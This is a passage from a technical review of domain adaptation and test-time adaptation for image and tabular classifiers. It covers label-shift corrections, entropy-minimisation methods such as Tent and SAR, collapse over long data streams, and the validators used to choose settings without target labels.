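FixMatch is the best method for images. At the most extreme shifts, however, recomputed statistics and Tent often beat all the others once corrected, and they need far less computation. For the two tabular datasets, CDAN with both corrections had the highest average, less than a point above a reweighted source-only model. For text, Garg and colleagues name the reweighted source-only model as the best, at 89.1%, up from 86.8% without reweighting. Simple self-training with reweighting alone is slightly higher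 in their results table, at 89.3%, but the difference means little with a single text dataset.

The effect of the corrections varies widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On the Camelyon tissue slides, the two corrections together raised accuracy with recomputed statistics from 85.7% to 89.3%. On FMoW, a set of satellite images from different years, they lowered DANN from 60.1% to 54.5% and CDAN from 60.8% to 55.2%. This contradicts a remark by Garg and colleagues that the corrections seem to help on all datasets. Resampling caused the drop, since reweighting alone raised both scores by more than a point. Unreliable predicted labels can't fully explain it, because resampling helped DANN on DomainNet (photographs, paintings, sketches and clip art), where DANN's accuracy was even lower. The best result on FMoW was 70.3%, from a source-only model with reweighted predictions.

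### Methods designed for changing proportions

Methods built for differing class proportions did surprisingly badly. On images, IWDAN averaged 70.8%, against 70.9% for plain DANN, and the class-weighted version of CDAN averaged 71.5%, against 71.4% for plain CDAN. At the most severe level, both often fell below the source-only model. Tachet des Combes and colleagues, who proposed them, had reported "vast improvements" when class proportions differed greatly.

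With unlimited data, class weighting and resampling with correct labels would have the same effect. Garg and colleagues suggest that they differ in practice because weights on the loss have little effect on large networks. The two studies may also have tested different methods. Garg and colleagues describe IWDAN as multiplying the classification loss by the estimated class ratios, whereas the original makes every class count equally in that loss. Garg and colleagues say they followed the original code, so the methods may differ only in how they are described.

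SENTRY, a self-training method that already includes resampling, averaged 66.1%, almost three points below the source-only model. Its training was often unstable, especially for networks that started from random weights. Garg and colleagues reran it on Office-Home with the smaller batches from the original SENTRY work. When adapting from product photographs to clip art, it reached 45.8% with the original class proportions, ahead of FixMatch at 41.5%. At $\alpha=0.5$, SENTRY fell to 27.3%, while FixMatch fell to 39.4%.

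### Later tests

Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, confirmed on CIFAR-10-C that recomputing the statistics can fail. When the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, it did worse than no adaptation. The pattern of mistakes was similar for every kind of corruption, with the network often mistaking images from common classes for similar classes, such as aeroplanes for ships.

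They train a small additional network to reverse this pattern. It is trained on labelled source batches with many different class proportions, and computes a correction from a batch's average prediction and average confidence. This raised accuracy by 5.7 points when the largest class was ten times the size of the smallest, and by 18.1 points when it was 100 times the size. Average predictions alone were not enough to detect the shift, because as the imbalance grew they first moved away from equal proportions and then, as the classifier became less confident, moved back towards them.

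Other work also treats the batch statistics as part of the problem. *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) warns of occasional "catastrophic failure" and updates only the channels that depend least on class proportions. *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts* (2023) trains an extra component to handle changed class proportions, but finds that reducing the bias in the batch statistics also matters.

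The evidence on resampling is less favourable. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) reports that balancing the predicted target classes on Office-Home lowered accuracy averaged over classes by about 1%, so its method omits the step. In RLSbench, resampling had little effect on DANN and CDAN on the same dataset.

### Why it helps when label shift fails

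Garg and colleagues don't explain why a correction derived from label shift works when the classes also look different in the target. They say that its success depends on how the classes change, and that explaining it mathematically would be an important contribution. There are several partial explanations.

The confusion-matrix method relies on a weaker assumption than label shift. It works if, within each class, the classifier makes each kind of mistake equally often in both domains. This can hold even when the images change a great deal, particularly if the network has adapted to the change. In line with this, Garg and colleagues generally estimated class proportions better with adapted networks than with source-only ones on images and tables, though not on text.

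An inaccurate estimate can also be better than none. In the example where 90% of the target's ill patients have the marker, suppose 80% of the target patients are ill. The estimate is then 93%, which is 13 points too high, but keeping the source's 50% would be 30 points too low. If half the target patients are ill, as in the source, the estimate is 58% and the correction only does harm. This fits the RLSbench results, in which reweighting helped under severe shifts and sometimes hurt under mild ones. Accuracy also depends only on which class gets the highest predicted probability, so rough weights often give the same predictions as exact ones.

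*Robust Satisficing Ensemble* (2026) designed a related method for label shift, but the method also helped under other shifts. The paper conjectures that broader shifts may systematically change the error rates of whole classes, so a method less sensitive to those rates could help there too. This conjecture is not part of the paper's formal guarantee.

The size of the gains also depends on how Garg and colleagues simulated the shifts. When one class makes up nearly all of the target, even a crude estimate of the class proportions improves accuracy by ruling out classes that are almost absent. González and colleagues note that critics have called similar simulations unrealistic. Resampling changes the class proportions but not how each class looks, whereas both can change in a real epidemic.

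## Adapting continuously to data that arrive in sequence

A deployed model usually receives its data as a *stream*, whereas the previous sections mostly assumed that someone collects a set of target data and adapts the model to it before using it. A hospital's scans arrive a few at a time, a screening clinic may send scans from fifty healthy patients in a row, two scanners may feed one queue, and a technician may change a setting without telling anyone. The model has to classify each batch when it arrives and usually sees it only once.

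Recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics on each new batch is possible in a stream, but each of these conditions breaks a premise of batch-statistics adaptation.

| Condition | Premise it breaks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small batches | The batch is large enough to estimate the target's mean and variance | The statistics are noisy |
| Runs of one class | The batch has the same class mix as the source | The correction removes features that identify the class |
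| Several shifts mixed together | One scale and one offset per channel suit every image | The statistics fit none of the shifts |
| Changes without notice | Earlier data have the same distribution as the current image | Anything carried over from earlier batches is out of date |

The standard test for adaptation to changing streams leaves out most of these problems. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* describes it as a fixed sequence of corruptions, each applied to the same number of images, with the images within each corruption drawn independently. According to the survey, several of the conditions above are likely to occur together in real use.

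### Tent

Most methods for streams build on Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed for a model that has only its own weights and the incoming data. Tent recomputes the statistics and also trains the scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ of every normalisation layer, which make up less than 1% of the weights. It has no labels, so it trains them to lower the entropy of the predictions,

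$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$. Entropy is zero when the network is certain and highest when all classes are equally likely.

1. Discard the source statistics, and freeze all weights except $\gamma$ and $\beta$.
2. Pass a batch through the network. Each normalisation layer uses the mean and variance of that batch.
3. Output the predictions.
4. Compute the average entropy of the predictions, and change each $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by one gradient step: $\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta\,\partial H/\partial\gamma$, and likewise for $\beta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
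5. Keep the new values for the next batch, and return to step 2.

(The diagram in the Tent paper has a plus sign in step 4, and the 2026 survey repeats it. A plus sign would raise the entropy.)

On ImageNet-C, Tent reduced the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone. When adapting from SVHN's house numbers to MNIST's handwritten digits, Tent reduced the error from 18.2% to 10.0% in one pass over the data, while recomputed statistics alone reduced it to 15.7%. When adapting from MNIST to SVHN, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Wang and colleagues shuffled the data and adapted to one shift at a time, with batches of 64 or 128 images.

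The reasons given for minimizing entropy are that confident predictions are more often correct and that entropy rises with the severity of a corruption. But these are correlations across images, and they don't imply that making a network more confident about an image makes its prediction more likely to be right.

### How lower entropy strengthens a mistake

Suppose a network has one feature, with values of −3 and −1 for healthy patients and 1 and 3 for ill ones. The four values are equally common in the source. The feature passes through a batch-normalisation layer with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, and the output $u$ is the log-odds of illness, so the predicted probability is $p=1/(1+e^{-u})$. With source statistics, the network classifies every patient correctly.

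The next batch contains only healthy patients, half with the value −3 and half with −1. Its mean is −2 and its standard deviation is 1, so the outputs are −1 and 1. Half of these healthy patients now have a predicted 73% chance of being ill.

For two classes, the gradient of the entropy is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial u}=-u\,p(1-p),$$

so lowering the entropy moves $u$ away from zero, whichever side it is on. Here the effects on $\beta$ cancel and $\gamma$ grows. With a learning rate of 1, ten steps on batches like this raise $\gamma$ to 2.96. The average entropy falls from 0.58 to 0.20, and the network is now 95% sure that the misclassified patients are ill. Half the patients are still misclassified. Learning rates in practice are much lower, so the same change takes more batches.

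Entropy minimisation can also make correct predictions wrong. Suppose a network without batch normalisation has log-odds $\gamma z+\beta$ for a feature $z$, again starting with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$. A shift has moved healthy patients close to the boundary, so $z$ is −0.2 for them and 1 for ill patients. Each batch has equal numbers of both, and every prediction is initially correct. The ill patients affect the gradient more because their log-odds are further from zero, so $\beta$ rises. With a learning rate of 1, the log-odds of the healthy patients turn positive after four steps, and the network then classifies everyone as ill, with more certainty after each further step.

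This is called *collapse*, where the network assigns every input to one or a few classes. Wang and colleagues note that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution: give the most likely class a probability of 1. They say that training on whole batches with shared parameters prevents this. The example shows that it doesn't always, because a shared offset can move all the predictions in the same direction.

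With batch normalisation, the same data would not cause collapse. Subtracting the batch mean of 0.4 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.6 gives −1 and 1, and the effects on $\beta$ cancel. This may help explain a result in *Adapt in the Wild*. On shuffled images with severe Gaussian noise, Tent worked well on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation but lowered the accuracy of one with group normalisation.

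In *Adapt in the Wild*, as the network with group normalisation collapsed, its gradients first became much larger, then fell to almost zero, and it increasingly predicted a single class. At moderate severity, the gradients stayed in a stable range and the network didn't collapse. The formula above is consistent with the fall to zero, since $u\,p(1-p)$ is close to zero when $u$ is large. Further entropy minimisation therefore gives a collapsed network almost no gradient and can't repair it.

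### SAR and its extension

*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR, a 2023 method that adds three safeguards to Tent. SAR is for networks with group or layer normalisation, whose statistics don't depend on the batch.

- It skips images with high entropy, which tend to produce large gradients. With 1,000 classes, the threshold is $0.4\ln 1000\approx 2.76$, the entropy of a prediction spread evenly over about 16 classes.
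- It computes the gradient at slightly altered weights, chosen to raise the entropy as much as a small change can. This favours solutions where the entropy stays low even if the weights change a little, so a single bad update does less damage.
- It restores the original weights if the running average of the entropy becomes abnormally low, as it does in a collapsed network.

The extension, SAR², keeps a running average of the features of each predicted class and adds two penalties. One discourages correlations between features, and the other discourages confident predictions on the mean of the class averages, a point that should be ambiguous.

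The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, averaged over the 15 corruptions. "Class order" means all images of one class arrive before the next class begins. In the "no reset" rows, the images also arrive in class order, and the network carries what it has learned from one corruption to the next.

| Network | Stream | Unadapted | Tent | SAR | SAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
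| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | Class order | 18.0 | 2.1 | not tested | not tested |
| | One image at a time | 18.0 | 0.1 | not tested | not tested |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | Class order | 30.6 | 22.0 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| | One image at a time | 30.6 | 21.5 | 34.5 | 53.8 |
| | Corruptions mixed | 30.6 | 13.4 | 38.3 | 43.3 |
| | Class order, no reset | 30.6 | 0.4 | 27.4 | 49.3 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | Class order | 29.9 | 47.3 | 58.0 | 64.6 |
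| | One image at a time | 29.9 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 67.4 |
| | Corruptions mixed | 29.9 | 16.5 | 57.1 | 61.2 |
| | Class order, no reset | 29.9 | 2.3 | 60.9 | 63.4 |

Changing the normalisation layers helps but isn't enough. Tent's results for the transformer also vary widely by type of corruption, which the averages don't show. When images arrived in class order, Tent raised accuracy on foggy images from 47.4% to 69.3% but lowered it on images with shot noise from 6.7% to 1.4%.

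Most of SAR's gain comes from the entropy filter. For the transformer, filtering alone raised Tent's accuracy from 37.2% to 52.9%, averaged over the first three streams. Adding the altered gradient raised it to 55.8%, and then adding the reset rule raised it to 57.1%. But with group normalisation and no reset between corruptions, SAR's accuracy ended below that of the unadapted network. SAR² avoided this, though its learning rate was four to five times SAR's, so the two penalties may not account for the whole difference.

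Entropy minimisation can also worsen a network's confidence estimates while improving its accuracy. When *Adapt in the Wild* tested the transformer under mild conditions, Tent raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 47.9% but also raised its calibration error from 7.0% to 22.3%.

### Runs of one class

Consecutive frames from a car's camera mostly show the same kinds of object. NOTE, a 2022 method, addresses such streams. According to the 2026 survey, it computes statistics for each image separately, so that the rest of the batch doesn't affect them, and keeps a memory of earlier images. A memory balanced across classes lets a method train on several classes even while only one is arriving. However, single-image statistics depend on what the image shows as well as on how the camera recorded it.

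LAME, also from 2022, adjusts the predicted probabilities within a batch so that images with similar features get similar labels. This is most useful when many images in the batch belong to the same class. The network's weights never change, so a bad batch can't damage the predictions for later ones.

A class-balanced memory doesn't guarantee stability over long streams. RoTTA, a later method, combines such a memory with more robust batch-normalisation statistics. It did well on a long stream of corrupted CIFAR-10 images but collapsed almost completely on another long stream, as the next experiment shows.

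### Long streams and periodic resets

Short tests can miss collapse in a model that adapts continuously. RDumb (2023) introduced the Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC) benchmark, in which one corruption gradually gives way to another over a very long stream. The paper's method, also called RDumb, adapts a network and restores its original weights at regular intervals.

*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) compares RDumb with more elaborate methods on five long streams. One is CCC. The other four are standard test sequences, each repeated 20 times: CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R (paintings, sketches and other renditions of ImageNet classes) and a version of DomainNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

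| Method | Average, batches of 10 | Average, batches of 64 | CCC, batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 36.4 | 36.4 | 16.8 |
| Recomputed statistics | 42.1 | 46.4 | 27.3 |
| Tent | 14.5 | 17.4 | 1.2 |
| SAR | 44.1 | 49.6 | 22.3 |
| EATA | 47.6 | 50.5 | 36.3 |
| RDumb | 46.2 | 53.3 | 37.0 |
| RoTTA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 1.1 |
| CoTTA | 16.9 | 42.7 | 8.3 |
| AdaContrast | 26.0 | 38.2 | 2.4 |

With batches of 64, RDumb had the highest average of the methods tested. Tent did far worse than recomputing the statistics alone. Tent also normalises each batch by its own statistics, so the difference came from its accumulated gradient steps. Recomputed statistics carry nothing over from one batch to the next, so errors can't build up. They can still be worse than no adaptation. On DomainNet with batches of 10, they lowered accuracy from 54.7% to 49.6%.

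EATA, which did best among the methods in the table with batches of 10, also minimises entropy but filters out uncertain images and those that add little new information. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that later methods adopted its entropy threshold, and SAR is one of them. To protect important weights, EATA also uses information computed from source data, which may not be available. Filtering doesn't make up for unsuitable statistics. When ImageNet-C images arrived in class order, EATA reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with batch normalisation to 0.9%.

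### Teachers that drift

CoTTA, AdaContrast and RoTTA use two copies of the network. The *student* learns from the predictions or features of the *teacher*, and the teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n=b\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1}+(1-b)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n,$$

usually with $b=0.999$. The averaging is meant to give more stable predictions than the student's own. But after $n$ batches, the original weights contribute directly only a share $b^n$ to the teacher, and the rest comes from students that may have learned mistakes. These mistakes then become training targets for the next student.

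The usual ImageNet-C stream has 15 corruptions with 5,000 images each, or about 1,170 batches of 64. The original weights' direct share falls to 31% after one pass and 10% after two. Sójka and colleagues found that accuracy began to fall after the second or third pass when they used this kind of teacher with a simple training loss and no other safeguards. With $b=0.9999$, the original weights' share declines ten times more slowly. In their test of CoTTA, the method did better with this value than with a frozen teacher over 20 passes, but much worse over 100.

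One proposal is to freeze the teacher's weights ($b=1$). With a moving teacher, 21 of 40 combinations of method, stream and batch size ended at least one percentage point less accurate than the unadapted model, and freezing the teacher reduced that number to three. It also raised AdaContrast's average accuracy in batches of 10 from 26.0% to 48.8%, which is higher than EATA's.

Freezing the teacher also limits how much the student can learn. With batches of 64, it reduced CoTTA's accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C stream from 52.8% to 35.4%. It doesn't make every learning rate safe either. When Sójka and colleagues multiplied RoTTA's learning rate by ten, the accuracy of the version with a frozen teacher fell from 32.9% to 4.1% on the same stream. They call choosing such settings an open problem, which the LAME paper and the benchmark *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) had raised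 earlier.

### Reset interval

A reset removes accumulated errors, but also everything useful the network has learned from the stream. If a method needs 50 batches to regain its accuracy, resetting every 1,000 batches lowers accuracy on 5% of the stream, while resetting every 100 lowers it on half. But if the network collapses after 200 batches, resetting every 1,000 leaves it collapsed most of the time. The interval therefore has to be longer than the time needed to adapt and shorter than the time to collapse, and both depend on the stream.

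MEMO resets after every image, the shortest possible interval. It makes many altered copies of the image, adapts the network to them, classifies the image and restores the weights. This keeps it stable whatever order the images arrive in, but the network can't learn from earlier images. On ImageNet-C sorted by class, MEMO raised the accuracy of the ResNet-50 with group normalisation only from 30.6% to 31.3%. It took more than 15 hours to process 50,000 images on one graphics processor, compared with under two minutes for Tent or SAR and just under four for SAR².

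A reset can also be triggered when a warning sign crosses a threshold, as in SAR, but a gradual decline may not trigger it. CoTTA instead restores a randomly chosen share of the weights at each step. According to the 2026 survey, this treats all weights as equally important, while a successor, PETAL, restores those with the least influence on the predictions. Neither CoTTA nor PETAL prevented collapse in the long streams.

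### Blending rate

In a stream, one can also blend each batch's statistics with those of earlier batches, by keeping a running average:

$$\mu\leftarrow(1-\lambda)\,\mu+\lambda\,\mu_{\text{batch}}.$$

A lower rate $\lambda$ averages over more batches but responds more slowly to a change. The table assumes independent batches of equal size, except in the last column, which concerns a run of one class.

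| $\lambda$ | As precise as averaging | Batches until 90% of the old mean is gone | Weight of the current run after 50 batches of one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 batch | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 19 batches | 22 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 199 batches | 230 | 39% |

With $\lambda=0.1$, the average is much less noisy, but a run of 50 batches from a single class still replaces almost all of it with that class's statistics. With $\lambda=0.01$, the run changes the average much less, but adapting to a new scanner takes 230 batches. No single value suits both long runs and frequent changes. The 2026 survey describes methods that adjust the rate during use, for example based on how much the current statistics differ from the source's. That difference can come from a new scanner, which requires faster updating, or from a run of one class, which requires slower updating.

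### Filtering

The entropy filter reduces computation as well as the risk of collapse. On images with severe Gaussian noise, SAR trained on only about a quarter of the 50,000 images. But the filter catches wrong predictions only when the network's confidence in them is low. With two classes, the same rule would skip any prediction with less than about 92% confidence. This would have prevented the harmful updates in both examples above, but it would not have excluded a patient whom the network misclassified with 95% confidence.

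A strict threshold can also leave too few images to learn from, and the ones that remain may come mostly from classes that are easy to recognise.

### When to stop training the weights

Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series*, propose an automatic rule for classification. Before deployment, they measure the average prediction entropy on validation data and store its 80th percentile. When the entropy of a new batch exceeds that value, the method refreshes the batch-normalisation statistics and skips the gradient steps.

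They tested both kinds of update on data from 2020 to 2025, predicting whether two American stock funds and the euro-dollar exchange rate would rise the next day. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | SPY (S&P 500 fund) | QQQ (Nasdaq-100 fund) | Euro-dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 50.4 | 50.3 | 51.6 |
| Refreshed statistics | 49.8 | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Trained scale and offset | 51.2 | 46.3 | 51.6 |

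The evidence is weak for Wu and colleagues' conclusion that refreshing the statistics is a safe default. With about 1,500 trading days in six years, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and refreshing lowered accuracy on SPY. They report a significant improvement in forecast loss for the exchange rate, but by their own sign convention the test shows that refreshing made the forecasts worse. The drop on QQQ shows that training the scale and offset can be harmful. The table doesn't separate the effect of the fallback rule from that of the updates.

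A rule that stops adaptation when entropy is high also wouldn't detect collapse, because a collapsed network's predictions have low entropy. SAR resets the model when entropy falls too low, so a system could use both limits.

The evidence from long streams for refreshing the statistics is stronger when batches are reasonably large and contain many classes. When batches are very small or consist of one class, it is safer to use the source statistics, or an unadapted network with group or layer normalisation. In the tests by Mehrbod and colleagues on severely corrupted images, an unadapted ResNet-50 with group normalisation was about as accurate as a batch-normalised one with recomputed statistics, but practitioners have to choose that architecture before training.

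## Choosing settings and checking an adapted model without target labels

Feature matching requires choosing a weight $\lambda$, a layer to match, a learning rate and a stopping point. Methods for streams require a learning rate and often a reset interval. In supervised learning, one chooses such settings by training several models and keeping the one that is most accurate on held-out labelled data. In adaptation, the goal is accuracy on the target, but there are no target labels to measure it with. A *validator* is a score used in place of that accuracy. It ranks models correctly only under some assumption about the shift, so choosing settings depends on such an assumption, just as adapting the model does.

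The stopping point alone can matter a lot. In RLSbench, Garg and colleagues compared stopping each run at its highest source accuracy with stopping it at its highest target accuracy. The difference was about 2 percentage points on images and 8 on tabular data.

### What each validator assumes

| Validator | Preferred model | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Most accurate on held-out source data | Models rank the same on source and target |
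| Importance-weighted validation | Lowest source loss after weighting by $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ | Covariate shift, and the source covers the target |
| Deep embedded validation (DEV) | The same, with weights computed from the features | Both conditions hold for the features |
| Entropy | Most confident on the target | Confident predictions are correct |
| Information maximisation | Confident for each image, varied over all images | The same, and classes are about equally common |
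| Soft neighbourhood density (SND) | Each target feature has many close neighbours | Dense groups of features are classes |

In the marker example from the first section, importance-weighted validation estimates the error of the rule "everyone is ill" at 39%. That estimate is correct under covariate shift, but the true error is 20% under label shift and 50% if the laboratory switched to a more sensitive test.

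DEV trains a discriminator on the features and turns its output into weights. The true weights average 1 over the source, so DEV uses the deviation from 1 in the sample to reduce noise:

$$\mathrm{DEV}=\bar L-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,W)}{\mathrm{Var}(W)}\,(\bar W-1),$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $L$ the weighted losses, and bars denote averages. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, print a plus sign in place of the minus, which would add noise. They also warn that the score can become extremely large when the weights hardly vary. Weights hardly vary when the discriminator can't separate the domains, which is what feature matching tries to achieve.

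SND turns each target feature's similarities to all the others into probabilities and averages their entropy over all the features. If 100 images form two tight, well-separated clusters of 50, each image has 49 equally close neighbours and the score is about $\ln 49 = 3.9$. If the network collapses and maps all 100 images to one point, the score rises to $\ln 99 = 4.6$, which is the best possible score.

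None of these validators can detect swapped classes. In the earlier example with the new scanner, one solution matched the features correctly and another swapped the healthy and ill classes. Both solutions have the same source accuracy, the same set of target features and the same set of predicted probabilities, so five of the six scores are equal. Importance weighting on the images themselves isn't possible, because the source contains no images like the new scanner's. *Reverse validation* labels the target with the adapted model, adapts a second model from the target back to the source, and measures its accuracy there. It can also give the swapped solution a perfect score, because a second swap undoes the first.

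### How much selection costs

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation: A Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) examined how researchers choose their settings. Of 49 papers from major conferences, 35 had official code, and in 33 of those the code used target labels for selection, alone or with another score. Six papers reported using reverse validation, importance weighting or DEV, but the code for five of them used target labels and the code for the sixth used entropy.

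They then reimplemented methods from 20 papers and tested them on 19 pairs of domains. For each method and pair, they tried 100 random settings at each of two feature layers, used target labels to choose the best, and repeated the training with those settings. The next table gives percent accuracy on held-out target images, averaged over classes. MCC, the last method in the table, trains the network to avoid dividing its predicted probability between classes.

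| Method | MNIST → MNIST-M | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 57.7 | 81.3 | 62.6 |
| CORAL | 69.6 | 83.2 | 63.2 |
| MMD | 72.4 | 85.1 | 65.0 |
| DANN | 93.8 | 86.7 | 65.7 |
| CDAN | 88.1 | 85.3 | 66.0 |
| MCC | 63.1 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

In the CDAN paper, CDAN beat DANN by 4.4 points on Office-31 and 6.2 on Office-Home. With equal tuning, CDAN trails DANN by 1.4 points on Office-31 and leads by 0.3 on Office-Home. In papers from 2021, the best method beat DANN by an average of 20.3 points on the Office-Home pair with the largest gap. In the reimplementation, the largest such gap was 7.9 points.

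To test validators, Musgrave and colleagues recorded 1.36 million evaluations of models during training, on 11 of the pairs, and used each validator to choose among all methods, settings and stopping points. They repeated the test without models whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's, because models with poor source accuracy are rarely good on the target. The best recorded models had an average target accuracy of about 82% over the 11 pairs. After the filtering, the models chosen by information maximisation averaged 69%, those chosen by DEV 68%, and those chosen by SND 3%, which is what guessing would give. The source-only model averaged about 71% on the same pairs, though on a different split of the images. Even with the better two validators, imperfect selection therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, which is more than the difference between most methods.

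This is a hard test for a validator, because it will pick a bad model over tens of thousands of others if that model has an extreme score. The losses were smaller when the method was already fixed. For DANN, DEV lost 5.5 points on average, but the standard deviation across pairs was 6.5 points, so the average is a poor predictor of the loss on a new shift.

### Later rankings

Musgrave and colleagues (2022) ranked validators on a million saved models from ten methods and 31 pairs of domains. Source accuracy was the best validator for six of the ten methods, including DANN, CDAN and MMD. For these three, the models it selected still scored 5.0 to 5.4 points lower than those selected with target labels.

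The model with the highest source accuracy was often the unadapted one, because training started from the source-only model and matching usually lowers source accuracy somewhat. On the twelve pairs from DomainNet, DANN averaged 57.2% when target labels chose the settings, while the source-only model averaged 50.3%. Selection by source accuracy also gave 50.3%, because it in effect chose the source-only model on every pair. From MNIST to MNIST-M, the same rule reduced DANN from 92.2% to 57.6%, which is also the source-only figure. Selecting by source accuracy is fairly safe, but it can remove the whole benefit of adaptation.

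One of the new validators, ClassAMI, groups the features into clusters and measures how well the clusters agree with the predicted classes. Combined with MCC, it averaged 60.9% on DomainNet, more than ten points above the source-only model. From MNIST to MNIST-M, the same combination scored 49.9%, below the source-only model's 57.6%.

Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, tested 15 validators, including several earlier measures of cluster quality. They split the target data into adaptation, validation and test sets. The V-measure, which like ClassAMI compares clusters with predicted classes, had the best average rank over 21 pairs of domains. The source-only model's accuracy was 63.5%, and the table gives the accuracy of the adapted models selected with each validator.

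| Method | SND | Entropy | Source accuracy | V-measure | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 40.1 | 61.1 | 63.8 | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| DANN | 46.5 | 62.8 | 62.4 | 64.6 | 68.3 |
| MCC | 35.1 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 69.7 | 72.4 |

Choosing models by V-measure kept about 70% of the gain possible with target labels for MCC, but only 22% for DANN. A bad choice can also leave a model no better than the source-only model, since only 25% of all saved DANN models and 30% of MMD models beat it, compared with 43% for MCC.

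The two groups disagree about which target images to use for validation. The 2021 study used the images the network had adapted to, on the grounds that overfitting was unlikely without labels. Ericsson and colleagues compared both options, and held-out images led to better choices for all the top validators. A network can learn to give confident, well-clustered predictions for the particular images it adapts to. Holding images out leaves fewer for adaptation.

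Including the source-only model among the candidates does not reliably prevent a bad choice. Ericsson and colleagues tried this with Tent, resetting the network after every batch. On CIFAR-10-C the safeguard was hardly needed, since most validators chose models with about 84% accuracy, against 71% without adaptation. On Office-Home no validator chose models that did better than the source-only model, which had 57.0% accuracy. Selection by the V-measure gave 55.9%, and selection by entropy gave 2.4%, because a collapsed network makes very confident predictions.

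Choosing settings on a labelled third domain, such as those in WILDS, avoids these scores, but the settings that work best there may not suit the target. Settings copied from published work may also not suit a new target if researchers tuned them with a benchmark's target labels, and this problem is harder to notice.

### Combining models instead of choosing one

Dinu, Holzleitner and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation*, keep all the trained models $f_1,\dots,f_l$ and compute a weighted sum $\sum_i c_i f_i$ of their outputs. The weights minimise the squared error on the target, estimated by importance weighting:

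$$c=G^{-1}g,\qquad G_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[f_i(x)^\top f_j(x)\big],\qquad g_i=\mathbb{E}_{p_s}\left[\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,y^\top f_i(x)\right].$$

$G$ measures how similar the models' outputs are on the target and needs no labels. $g$ measures how well each model fits the reweighted source labels.

In the marker example, with ill coded as 1 and healthy as −1, the formula gives a weight of 0.6 to the rule "ill if the marker is present" and 0 to the rule "everyone is ill". The weighted sum is then 0.6 for people with the marker and −0.6 for people without it. These values correspond to illness probabilities of 80% and 20%, which are correct under covariate shift. Under label shift, both weights should be 0.44, but the data available for computing them are the same as under covariate shift.

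Dinu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the excess error of their combination is at most twice that of the best possible combination. Excess error is the error beyond that of a model that predicts the true average label for every input. The proof assumes covariate shift and a bounded ratio $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$, and it does not account for errors in estimating that ratio.

The weighted combination beat importance-weighted validation and DEV on all seven datasets of text, images and sensor readings. Much of the gain seems to come from combining models rather than from the choice of weights. On the Amazon reviews, averaged over eleven adaptation methods, accuracy was 78.8% for the weighted combination, 78.7% for a simple majority vote, 78.1% for the best single model, chosen with target labels, and 77.2% for importance-weighted validation. A majority vote needs no density ratio, but it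 fails if most of the models are bad.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement and confidence

Once a model is chosen, its user still needs to know how accurate it is. One family of estimates uses the rate at which independently trained networks agree, which requires no labels. For many shifts, researchers have found that the source and target accuracies of different networks lie close to a line,

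$$\Phi^{-1}(a_t)=k\,\Phi^{-1}(a_s)+b,$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the two accuracies and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The agreement rates of pairs of networks often lie close to the same line. One can then find $k$ and $b$ from agreement and apply them to the source accuracy. Suppose $b=0$, and two networks agree on 93% of source images and 87% of target images. Then $k=1.13/1.48=0.76$, and a network with 95% source accuracy should have about 90% on the target.

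Kim and colleagues found that networks follow both lines much more closely after test-time adaptation, even on shifts where unadapted networks followed them poorly. This makes the estimate more useful for adapted networks. It still assumes that agreement and accuracy follow the same line, which only target labels can confirm. For example, if all the networks swap the same two classes on the target, they agree as often there as on the source, and the estimate is 95% when the true accuracy is 5%.

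*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, which also contains the impossibility result described in the first section, uses confidence instead. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy, then estimates target accuracy as the share of target examples above the same threshold. This assumes that the threshold works equally well on the target, and entropy minimisation can easily break that assumption by making every prediction more confident.

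Disagreement between two models gives a weaker result that needs no assumption. Two models can't both be right where they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least their rate of disagreement. If the adapted and source-only models disagree on 30% of target examples, at least one of them has an error rate of at least 15%. Their accuracies also can't differ by more than 30 percentage points.

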